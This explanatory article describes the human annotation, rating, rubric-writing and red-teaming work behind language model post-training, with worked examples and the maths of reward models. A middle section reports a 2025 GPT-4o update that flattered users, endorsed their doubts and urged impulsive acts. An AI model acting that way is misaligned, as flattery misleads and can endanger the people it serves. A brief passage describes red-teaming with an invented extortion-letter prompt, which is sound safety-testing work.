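# The human work of post-training: annotation, rating and preference writing behind generative AI

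## Where people enter the making of a language model

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train them in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. *Post-training*, which is all the training that follows, turns the text predictor into a usable assistant or an agent that carries out tasks with other software.

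Most of the people whose writing goes into pretraining wrote it for other readers. For post-training, developers pay people to produce new material, such as answers for a model to imitate and judgments of the model's own answers. These people are *data workers*, a term for anyone paid to write, rate, compare, classify or check data for training or testing a model. Companies and researchers also call them annotators, raters, labellers or AI trainers.

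### What pretraining leaves undone

Pretraining doesn't require people to grade the model's output. The model predicts the next word in a document, and the training software compares the prediction with the word that actually follows. This lets developers use very large amounts of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. This included web pages, reference works, source code and text generated by other AI models.

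A model trained this way learns to continue a text, which is different from answering a request. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave Kahn (2022) an example in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*. Someone who asked GPT-3, the company's main model at the time, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might well get back similar requests, such as to explain climate change or the big bang. That is a sensible prediction, because the original request could easily come from a list of exercises, where more exercises would follow.

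A bigger language model is not necessarily better at following instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, attribute this to the training objective, which is to predict the next token on a web page rather than to follow a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A pretrained model also tends to reproduce the patterns in its data, including harmful and biased speech, as Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

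A pretrained model already has much of the ability it needs. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes post-training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users had trouble drawing out. The procedure used less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pretraining, which left little room for teaching the model anything new. That figure applies to one system from 2022, but it explains how a few dozen people could change the behaviour of a model trained on a good part of the web.

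### Post-training, step by step

InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 retrained to follow instructions, and its three training steps are still the usual way to explain the method. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose the roughly 40 contractors they hired.

The contractors first wrote *demonstrations*, example answers for the model to imitate. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to reproduce these answers, a procedure called *supervised fine-tuning*. A prompt is the text a user types in, and the training set contained about 13,000 of them. Contractors also had to write some of the prompts, because the researchers needed a first batch of plain instructions and customers seldom sent any to the original GPT-3, which handled them badly. Some of these prompts were arbitrary tasks the contractors invented. Others were based on uses that prospective customers had described when they applied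 for access.

In the next step, *preference comparisons*, the fine-tuned model produced several answers to the same prompt and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. The researchers used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. A reward model can score any answer, including those no person has seen.

The last step was reinforcement learning. The model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and the training procedure made high-scoring answers more likely. This step used about 31,000 prompts from customers and no new human labels; the only human judgements were those already built into the reward model. Training a model to score well on a reward model built from human judgements is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Developers can repeat the second and third steps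 with new comparisons of the improved model's answers. Some now use related methods, such as direct preference optimization, which train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Coyne notes that these methods still rely on human judgements.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. Because these contractors had also helped train the model, Ouyang and colleagues brought in other raters who had produced none of the training data, and they favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. But both groups came from the same two suppliers, Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the wider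 public would prefer. The researchers wrote that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves.

Two other sources of reward are now used alongside the reward model. One is software, which can often check a mathematics answer against a known solution or run a program through a set of tests. People write the problems and provide the means of checking them where these don't already exist. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) explains that reward models apply to almost anything but can be opaque, while automatic checks are reliable but only work for tasks with a checkable outcome.

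A legal memo or a piece of advice has no such outcome, so developers have turned to *rubrics*, which are lists of weighted criteria for grading an answer. People supply the criteria, though models can also draft them. A second language model usually grades the answer on each criterion, and the training software combines the results into one score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes strong dependence on the quality of the grader as a drawback of this method.

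Current assistants are trained with a mixture of these methods, so human contributions are now one kind of signal among several, some of which come from machines. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", followed by reinforcement learning on reward signals from many sources. These signals reflect whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the weight developers give each one shapes the resulting model.

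### From video clips to chatbots

Learning from human comparisons is older than chatbots. Researchers had trained simple systems on human ratings for years before Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made the approach work for the larger neural networks of the time in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari video games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better clip in each pair. Each choice typically took three to five seconds.

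OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a way to teach tasks that people can recognise when done well but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a rule. It reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, which took roughly an hour to make. People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did, because a reward predictor trained on their comparisons covered the rest. Later language models also rely on a learned reward to reduce how much people have to judge.

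Over the next few years researchers applied the method to text, first for narrow tasks such as summarizing. In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model for its paying customers, and that November it released ChatGPT, trained in much the same way. People who had never used a raw text predictor began using one that had been post-trained, and other developers adopted the approach.

When OpenAI screened people to work on InstructGPT, it tested how well they spotted sensitive prompts and responded to them, and did not require a particular profession. Since about 2024, developers have increasingly sought credentialed professionals, because once a model writes fluently about law and medicine, a rater without training in those fields cannot reliably tell a good answer from one that is merely plausible. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that it had worked with "experienced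 professionals" to create data representing real-world knowledge work, but did not give the number of people or the amount of data.

General raters still work on language models. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which describes the models' training and testing, Anthropic said that it engages crowd workers through data work platforms. The tasks it named were preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

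### Neighbouring kinds of work

Post-training data work differs from content moderation, though people often group the two. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of American data workers by a union and an advocacy group, treats moderation, annotation, model training and model evaluation as parts of one chain of production. A social media moderator decides whether a user's post may stay on a platform, while a data worker in post-training judges what a model has written, and that judgement alters what the model writes next. Moderation still affects language models indirectly, because moderators have already sifted much of the social media text that developers collect for pretraining.

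Image labelling is an older kind of data work. To train the vision system of a self-driving car, workers outline the pedestrians and traffic signs in thousands of photographs. They describe material that already exists, and there is usually a correct answer about where a pedestrian stands. There is no such answer about which of two letters of condolence is better. Labelling and preference work do overlap, though. Some data workers on language models also attach labels, for example to mark a passage as hateful. Rating search results, a job that predates chatbots, closely resembles preference comparison. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for the vendor Telus, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the work consists of ranking the output of two versions of the search algorithm, shown side by side.

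### Feedback that users give for free

Developers collect preference data from their users as well as from data workers, and they list the two sources together. OpenAI stated in the system card for GPT-5.6 that its training data included information from users, human trainers and researchers. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes a similar list for Claude 4, which includes data-labelling services, paid contractors and users who had opted in.

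The simplest form of human feedback is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out of training rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. Anthropic stores the entire related conversation when someone uses its buttons.

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can mislead developers when used to train a model. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged them towards impulsive acts. The company began to withdraw it three days later. The update had added a reward signal based on these ratings, among other changes. OpenAI judged that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable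 answers. This early assessment covered several changes made at once, so it does not isolate the effect of the ratings. But it suggests why developers would still pay people to judge answers by written instructions, even though millions of users rate them for free.

Users also give feedback without pressing a feedback button, by complaining in the conversation. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5% were further attempts at the same request with some correction or clarification, and only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn of a conversation, corrections made up 83% of what users wrote. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) is more guarded about the value of such feedback, which it finds useful for understanding users but noisy as a training signal.

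Public voting sites come closest to the paid task. On Chatbot Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023, a visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can vote for either one, call a tie or declare both bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site hides the models' names until after the vote so that reputation cannot sway it. The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA, because preference data in languages other than English is scarce. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues reported in *compar:IA* (2026) that volunteers, who received neither payment nor badges, had cast more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. The government publishes the votes for anyone to use, and one intended use is RLHF.

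Visitors to these sites choose their own prompts, which is the attraction, but it means nobody can direct them to the tasks on which a model most needs correction. On compar:IA, science, technology and education account for nearly a third of the topics, perhaps because schools and universities use the site so much. Many people come to Chatbot Arena to test models rather than to get something done, and their conversations are shorter than everyday ones and contain more odd or ill-defined requests.

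These votes still have commercial value. Chatbot Arena is now a company called Arena, which sells AI developers detailed analyses based on its visitors' judgements. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) put Arena's annualized revenue at $100 million, eight months after the paid service began. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said it competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, companies that pay people for their judgements.

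## What the workers do: writing, comparing, rating and classifying

Visitors to Chatbot Arena only vote on pairs of answers. Paid data workers make the same kind of choice, but they also write answers, rate them on separate qualities and draw up the criteria that other people or models use for rating. Some spend days producing paperwork for fictional companies. The time each task takes also varies. The contractors who compared video clips for Christiano and colleagues in 2017 spent a few seconds on each choice, while some of the expert tasks that developers now buy take most of a working day.

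Job titles give little idea of which task a person does. Respondents to AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey included AI trainers, content writers, LLM evaluators and internet safety evaluators. A project may split one piece of work among people who never meet. *你可能會是下個目標* ("You may be the next target"), a feature based on interviews with more than 30 data workers, describes people who write grading criteria, others who grade those criteria, and others who use them to grade a chatbot's answers.

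Confidentiality agreements stop most workers from showing anyone a real task, so this example is invented. A tenant types, “I moved out six weeks ago and my landlord still hasn't returned my deposit. What can I do?” The tenant doesn't say where the flat was, and the rules on deposits depend on the location.

### Writing prompts and model answers

A worker who writes prompts starts from a brief, such as a request for everyday legal questions, and writes a message that a user might type. Much of the difficulty is sounding like a user. People leave out facts that matter, as a tenant with a legal question might, and a prompt that included every relevant detail would prepare the model for requests it will seldom receive.

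For a demonstration, the worker sees the prompt and an empty box, and writes the answer the model ought to give. There is a good deal to decide. The worker could ask where the tenant lived and stop there, which is safe but leaves the tenant with nothing to do in the meantime. Explaining one country's rules in detail would help only if the guess about the country were right. A reasonable demonstration might be:

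> The deadline for returning a deposit depends on where you rented. If you tell me the country or state, I can be more exact. In the meantime, you could write to your landlord with the date you moved out and the amount of the deposit, and ask for either the money or a list of deductions. I'd suggest keeping a copy, along with your lease and any photos from the day you left.

The model learns to reproduce the worker's text in supervised fine-tuning. According to *你可能會是下個目標*, people in the trade often call such an ideal answer a "golden output". Some projects also require a *reasoning trace*, in which the worker explains every step that led to the answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. In a trace for the tenant, the worker might first note that the location is missing, then separate the advice that holds almost anywhere from the advice that depends on local law. An experienced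 housing adviser would probably see the answer at once and have to reconstruct the steps afterwards.

Demonstrations can be much longer than this, and some are spoken. The same feature describes Chris, a reality television writer who accepted an offer to write an entire science fiction screenplay for a major AI company. An aspiring screenwriter recorded a pretend request to a chatbot for a workout plan, with cookware clattering in the background.

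Sometimes a developer wants only prompts that its model cannot yet handle. Workers call these "stumpers". The tenant's question would make a poor stumper, since current chatbots answer such questions well. Finding a stumper takes time because models fail on unexpected tasks. For example, a model that solves advanced physics problems may recommend changing between train lines that don't connect. A retail specialist in *你可能會是下個目標* tried to stump models with requests for analytics dashboards. Her target time per task fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. She eventually asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a prompt that they couldn't answer. Data companies forbid workers to use AI in their tasks, and *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for doing so.

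### Choosing between answers

In a preference comparison, the worker sees a prompt with two or more answers from the model and decides which is better. Suppose the model has produced these two for the tenant:

- **Answer A.** “I'm so sorry! I've had a bad landlord too and I know what that's like. Landlords have 30 days to return a deposit, so yours has already broken the law. Write and ask for the money.”
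- **Answer B.** “Deposit rules vary by location. Please state yours. Meanwhile, send the landlord a written request giving the amount and your moving-out date.”

Answer A is warmer, and more satisfying to someone who is angry with a landlord. But it gives one deadline as though it applied everywhere, and it lays claim to an experience that a computer program cannot have had. Answer B is curt and correct. A completed comparison form might look like this:

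| Field | Worker's entry |
|---|---|
| Better answer | B |
| Strength of preference (much better, clearly better, slightly better, about the same) | Clearly better |
| Reason | A gives a 30-day deadline without knowing where the tenant lived. |

Forms differ in the judgments they let workers record. Christiano and colleagues let their contractors mark two clips as equally good or impossible to compare. OpenAI's contractors on InstructGPT ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields more comparisons for the same amount of reading. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

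The strength field distinguishes slight preferences from strong ones. Without it, a worker who finds B slightly better submits the same judgement as one who thinks A could cost the tenant money. A comparison still leaves out much of the worker's judgement. If the form has no space for a reason, the developer learns that the worker preferred B but not that A had a more sympathetic opening, which a better answer would have kept. Some workers told AWU-CWA and TechEquity they were frustrated that they couldn't give nuanced feedback that might improve the tool.

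### Marking separate qualities

Separate ratings recover some of that detail. The worker gives each answer a mark for several qualities and often adds a critique in words. On a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), the tenant's two answers might get these marks:

| Quality | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the request | 4 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 5 |
| Clarity | 5 | 4 |
| Tone | 3 | 2 |

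These scales can be awkward to use. Answer A is kind, but part of the kindness is made up, and the worker has to reflect both in a single mark for tone. A critique can state such judgments separately. For B, it might read, “Correct and usable, but ‘Please state yours’ is brusque. Explain why the location matters.”

OpenAI published much of the form it used for InstructGPT. Contractors gave each answer an overall mark from 1 to 7, then answered yes-or-no questions about it. They recorded whether the answer failed to follow the instruction, made things up, or would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. They also recorded whether it contained sexual or violent content, gave harmful advice, or expressed an opinion. For borderline cases, OpenAI told contractors to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

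All this takes careful reading, and many workers must do it within a fixed time. Some employers assign each task an average estimated time. More than half of the survey respondents who worked under such a limit told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that it was often too short for them to do the task accurately.

### Project Lily

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media published an unusually detailed account of how OpenAI collects ratings. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) drew on leaked instruction guides, Slack messages, the rating system and prompts that users had typed into ChatGPT. Project Lily is OpenAI's internal codename for the work, and the company was hiring hundreds of contractors, known as prompt reviewers, to do it.

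A reviewer picks a task from a dashboard and then works through three stages:

1. **Reading.** The dashboard displays a real user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation. Above it there is sometimes a “user memories summary”, an overview of what that person has used ChatGPT for before.
2. **Summarising.** The reviewer writes down what the user seems to want ChatGPT to do.
3. **Rating.** The reviewer rates and critiques a set of answers that ChatGPT generated for the prompt.

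The summaries from the second stage would be useful to anyone checking the ratings. One reviewer might think the tenant wants sympathy and another that the tenant wants a legal deadline, and they would then rate Answers A and B quite differently. OpenAI can use the summaries to see whether two reviewers disagree about the answers or about what the tenant wants.

One guide describes an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent and gives helpful, accurate assistance in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Cox found in the documents that reviewers were training ChatGPT not to describe itself as if it were human, and to flatter users less. OpenAI had already had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because of its flattery, and lawsuits allege that the model's flattery contributed to several users' suicides.

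Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which retells Cox's findings, gives examples of the rule on human-like language. ChatGPT may write “I found some information” but not “as a chef, I like to...” or “I know what that's like”. Answer A breaks this rule twice in one sentence. Reviewers also check for emojis, condescension and too much “AI-speak”.

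These criteria mostly concern manner, whereas the yes-or-no questions for InstructGPT mostly concerned outright failures, such as ignoring the instruction or giving harmful advice. Models have improved a great deal since 2022, which may explain why OpenAI now pays people to notice a patronising phrase. But the two documents served different purposes, and the leaked guides cover only one of OpenAI's projects.

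It is less clear how far reviewers are responsible for accuracy. The guide Cox quotes lists accuracy as part of an excellent response, but Tech Times UK reports that reviewers flag only obvious mistakes, and takes this as a sign that other teams check the facts. Both accounts could be true if excellent responses must be accurate but reviewers aren't expected to research them. In that case, a reviewer would catch the made-up landlord in Answer A but could easily miss the deadline, which is also made up. One reviewer called the job “very rote” and complained that the rules kept changing and often contradicted one another.

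### The privacy of the conversations

Prompt reviewers don't see usernames, but a conversation can still identify someone. A tenant, for example, might paste in a letter with an address on it. The memory summary adds to the risk because it sometimes includes where in the world the user may live and other personal context. Cox saw prompts in which users asked ChatGPT to keep the contents to itself. A person who works with the prompts told him that users would not imagine “some contractor somewhere” analysing their conversations.

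OpenAI told Cox that conversations first go through a version of Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. OpenAI acknowledges in its description of the model that it can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous references, and can remove too little or too much when context is limited, especially in short passages. A guide instructs reviewers to escalate any task that contains personal information or raises a possible safety concern, so OpenAI evidently expects some personal details to get through. How often they do is unknown. Cox quoted none of the prompts, to protect his sources, so readers can't judge for themselves.

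This review is separate from OpenAI's safety monitoring, in which the company examines chats after detecting that a user may be planning to hurt someone. A user who knows about the monitoring might reasonably assume that no person will read an ordinary question about a deposit.

OpenAI discloses that it may use consumers' conversations to improve its models unless they opt out. According to Tech Times UK, its policy also allows a limited number of authorised staff and service providers to access user content for that purpose. But a reader could see both statements without realising that hundreds of contractors might be involved. 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer, and pointed to a help page only after the story had appeared.

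Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. Constantin writes that it does this for users who have turned the relevant setting on, and that Anthropic says it removes account identifiers first. Google's Gemini carries a notice that people review some saved chats. Unlike Claude users, ChatGPT users are included unless they opt out.

Constantin argues that European law already required OpenAI to tell ChatGPT's users before passing on their data. In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that an organisation must inform people before it shares their data. The court judged this duty from the point of view of the organisation that collected the data, regardless of whether the recipient could identify anyone. If that reasoning covers Project Lily, removing usernames doesn't release OpenAI from the duty. The case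 was between two EU bodies, though, and it was Constantin who applied the ruling to ChatGPT.

Companies paid outsiders to go through private conversations before chatbots existed. Fortune (2025) cites a 2019 Bloomberg report that Facebook paid contractors to transcribe users' audio chats, and that the contractors did not know how the company had obtained them. Workers on chatbot projects can know just as little about the conversations they review. A former journalist whom *你可能會是下個目標* calls Katya took a job through Mercor evaluating what seemed to be real conversations, many apparently from people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising their English. She rated how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate. Mercor's workers know the developer only as “the client”.

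### Writing a rubric

A rating applies to one answer, while a rubric can also be used on answers the model has not yet produced, which is a large part of its appeal to developers. Katya's first project at Mercor, before the one with the English learners, involved writing rubrics. Hundreds of people each wrote a prompt, then the ideal response, then a detailed checklist of what made the response ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

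Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, compared the work to a professor's marking scheme in an interview recorded in October 2025, Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*. A poet might write a rubric that gives the model a certain reward if a poem evokes a particular idea, another if its style suits the request, and a penalty if it contains something it shouldn't. For the tenant's question, a short rubric and the resulting scores could be:

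| Criterion | Points if true | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the rules depend on where the tenant rented, or asks where that was | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| Advises the tenant to ask for the money in writing | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Gives a single deadline as if it applied everywhere | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **−1** | **8** |

The worker who rated Answer B found it brusque, but it still gets the highest possible score because none of the three criteria concerns tone. Training a model on this rubric alone would not reward politeness. The worker therefore has to anticipate the many ways a future answer could meet every criterion and still be bad.

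Workers also have to word the criteria carefully. “Gives sound legal advice” is a poor criterion because the grader would have to work out what sound advice is, which is the problem the rubric was meant to solve. “Mentions the small claims court” is easy to check, but a correct answer would lose points if it concerned a place where tenants use some other procedure. Good criteria are specific enough for a grader with no knowledge of housing law to apply, and loose enough to allow answers that the worker didn't think of. These requirements conflict, which may be one reason a checklist can take hours to write.

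Foody distinguishes data that a model learns from directly, such as an example answer, from data used to measure success, such as a rubric or a test for a piece of code. He considers the second kind more valuable because the model can attempt a problem many times and learn from the score on each attempt. His company, Mercor, sells rubrics, so he has an interest in promoting this view, but his point about repeated attempts is sound.

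His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, objected, paraphrasing Immanuel Kant, that taste is exactly what a rubric cannot capture. If so, a poet's rubric would leave out the taste the poet was hired for. Foody answered that developers can use other data in such cases. People with good taste can repeatedly choose between pairs of answers until the model learns their preferences. Foody thus largely conceded the objection, at least for poetry. His answer also suggests using rubrics for the parts of a task that an expert can spell out and comparisons for the parts that the expert can only recognise. An expert could spell out most of what matters in the tenant's question.

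To decide which tasks should have rubrics in its AI Productivity Index, a test of how well models do professional work, Mercor surveyed hundreds of experts in each industry about how they spend their time. Consultants, for instance, reported what share of their time went to customer meetings, online research and analysis. Mercor then asked the experts to write prompts and rubrics to match. Foody treats time as a proxy for economic value because employers pay for it.

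### Classifying material and provoking bad answers

In a classification task, the worker assigns a passage of text, an image or a recording to a category from a list. The task need not involve a chatbot answer. For example, a worker who labels harmful language might have to label the sentence “He'll be sorry he kept my deposit” as *threat*, *harassment* or *neither*. The writer could be planning to hurt someone or to post a bad review. The rest of the conversation would probably make this clear, but the worker doesn't always have it and must submit a label anyway. A developer can use the labels to remove passages from training data or to train a program that detects similar ones. Short passages take little time to label, so a worker reads many of them, which can cause psychological harm when they are about violence or abuse.

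Other classification work is merely tedious. *你可能會是下個目標* describes a former online tutor called Ernest who listened to minute-long clips of dialogue at a tenth of normal speed and marked, to the millisecond, when each person started and stopped speaking. In many clips, someone was talking to a chatbot and interjecting “huh” or “I see”. Nobody had told him the purpose, but he assumed it was to make spoken conversations with AI flow more naturally. A graphic designer called Lindsay collected videos from Instagram Reels for Meta and tagged whatever was in them, on a project with about 5,000 other people.

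In safety testing, workers write requests for objectionable material. AWU-CWA and TechEquity describe this work, called *red-teaming*, as stress-testing a model with provocative prompts to bring out biased, inaccurate, invented or toxic answers. A tester might ask for a letter that threatens to spread rumours about the landlord's family unless the deposit arrives by Friday. The tester then decides whether the model's answer is unacceptable, and submits the prompt and the answer with a label for what went wrong. It also helps to test acceptable requests, because a model that refuses to write a firm letter threatening to take the landlord to court has failed too.

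### Building a workplace for the model

The tenant needs one answer to one question, but much office work runs for days and involves other people's files, messages and calendars. In October 2025 Foody said on Conversations with Tyler that models still had trouble with jobs that would take a person 50 or 100 hours, and with combining several tools. Developers now train models for such work in *simulated work environments*, artificial workplaces where a model practises tasks and receives a grade. Data workers create much of their contents.

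For what it calls “world-building”, Mercor brings together a group of lawyers, bankers, teachers, consultants or human resources managers to role-play a team in their own profession, according to *你可能會是下個目標*. The members get dedicated email accounts, calendars and chat apps, and produce a hundred or more documents for an imaginary venture, such as a mining company considering whether to go into data centres. One worker described several 16-hour days of writing slide decks, meeting notes and financial forecasts.

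Team members are instructed to behave like colleagues, so they have to decide what real colleagues would have written down, and where. They also have to keep the documents consistent. If the forecast and the meeting notes accidentally give different prices, a grader can't tell whether a model that used the wrong price made a mistake.

A second team takes over the finished world and looks for tasks in it that the model fails. They write a new rubric and ideal answer for each one, repeating the earlier kinds of work on a larger scale. From references to teams with names like “Management Consulting World No. 133”, workers guess that the whole operation involves hundreds of people, or perhaps thousands. Mercor has also bought Deeptune, a company that builds simulated work environments.

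OpenAI has asked contractors to describe tasks from their previous jobs and upload the files they produced, rather than summaries, according to a company presentation reported by Storyboard18, an Indian business news site. Real files don't have to be invented and are as untidy as actual office work, but they may belong to a former employer. OpenAI tells contractors to remove proprietary and personal information with a special scrubbing tool before they submit anything. The company declined to comment on the reports. Legal experts see a serious intellectual property risk because the arrangement relies on each contractor to recognise what is confidential.

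## How a worker's judgement changes the model

A worker's answer, choice or checklist can change a model only after software turns it into a number. For demonstrations and comparisons, the number is a *loss*, which is high when the model's output is far from what the worker submitted. The training software works out how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, adjusts every parameter slightly to lower it, and repeats this over many examples. In reinforcement learning, the number is a reward, and the adjustments raise it.

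In the formulas below, x stands for the prompt, ln for the natural logarithm and exp for its inverse, so exp(1) is about 2.72.

### Imitating a demonstration

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probabilities of the tokens the worker wrote. For a demonstration made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss L is

> L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

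Here p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) is the probability the model assigns to token yₜ, given the prompt x and all the earlier tokens. The sign Σ adds up the logarithms of these probabilities for every token in the demonstration. A model that assigned each of those tokens a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

The worker's answer to the tenant began, "The deadline for returning a deposit depends on where you rented." Suppose the model gives "depends" a probability of 0.1, because most texts in its training data continue with "is" and a number of days. The word adds 2.30 to the loss (−ln 0.1). If training raises the probability to 0.5, it adds 0.69. The formula weights every token equally, so "depends", which makes the legal point, counts no more than a word the worker could have replaced with a synonym.

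Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) counted the loss only on the answer's tokens, so the model learned to write answers and not prompts. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on its demonstrations for 16 passes. After the first pass, the loss on demonstrations held back from training rose, which is normally a reason to stop. But further passes still produced answers that people liked better, so a model can evidently become a better assistant while getting worse at predicting a worker's exact words.

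### Turning choices into scores

A comparison contains no text to imitate, so developers first use it to train the reward model. This is usually a language model whose final part, which predicts the next token, has been replaced by one that produces a single number. Workers never supply that number. They only choose, and the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects their choices to scores:

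> P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

P(A preferred) is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B, and r(A) and r(B) are the scores the reward model gives those answers. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher than B, and to 88% if A scores 2 points higher. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it. OpenAI set the zero point for InstructGPT so that its contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average.

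The loss for one comparison is

> L = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ(z) is shorthand for 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the same curve as above. Suppose an early version of the reward model gives the tenant's Answer A 1.0 and Answer B 0.5, but the worker chooses B. The gap is −0.5, so the reward model gave the worker's choice a probability of 38%, and the loss is 0.97. Once training has put B ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31. The adjustments also change the scores of similar answers, which is how one worker's click can affect answers that nobody has judged.

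This basic loss ignores how strongly the worker preferred the chosen answer. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic's 2022 work on preference training left out the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight. Meta asked workers for four degrees of preference and subtracted a margin m from the gap inside σ. The margin was larger for stronger preferences, so the chosen answer had to lead by more before the loss became small. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead multiplied the loss by the strength of the preference in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a set of human comparisons released by the chipmaker NVIDIA.

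Close judgements remain difficult for a reward model to learn. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with raters on 80.7% of the pairs in which they had called one answer "significantly better". Agreement fell to 54.7%, little better than guessing, on pairs in which they had called one answer "negligibly better" or were unsure.

### What a hundred raters teach

Suppose 100 people now compare the tenant's answers, and 73 of them prefer A because it is kinder. Turning the Bradley–Terry formula around gives the gap that fits their votes:

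> r(A) − r(B) = ln(73 / 27) ≈ 0.99

Now suppose a fifth of the raters click at random. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an inattentive rater's choice as a coin flip. The remaining four fifths still split 73 to 27, so the observed share for A is 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 50% = 68.4%. The fitted gap falls to ln(68.4 / 31.6), or about 0.77. That rate is plausible, since earlier studies reported noise in more than 20% of the labels in many preference datasets.

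Random clicks narrow the reward model's scoring gap in favour of the majority's choice, but they don't reverse it. Collecting more ratings doesn't correct a mistake that raters share. Answer A has an invented deadline, and if 73% of raters overlooked it, asking 10,000 people instead of 100 would still give a gap of 0.99.

The fitted gap also depends on how the developer combines the votes. Coyne distinguishes between giving the reward model the majority's verdict and giving it the share of votes. The loss is lowest at a gap of 0.99 if the model is given the share, but if it is given only the verdict that A won, the 27 dissenting votes are left out and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

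Few pairs get close to 100 ratings. The reward model learns from many pairs, each judged by one or a few people, and it needs more pairs to find the same pattern when some of the ratings are careless.

### Steering the language model

Reinforcement learning looks for the language model that makes the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over prompts and over the answers the model writes:

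> r(x, y) − β ln( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) )

In this formula, y is a complete answer, r(x, y) is its score from the reward model, p(y | x) is the probability that the model in training would write it, and p₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model would have written it. The starting model is normally the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer is now four times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is β × ln 4, or about 1.39β.

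Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model scores highly only because it has never seen anything like them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) adds that the penalty keeps answers varied. It also gives the ideal solution to this trade-off, which implies that for any two answers

> new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

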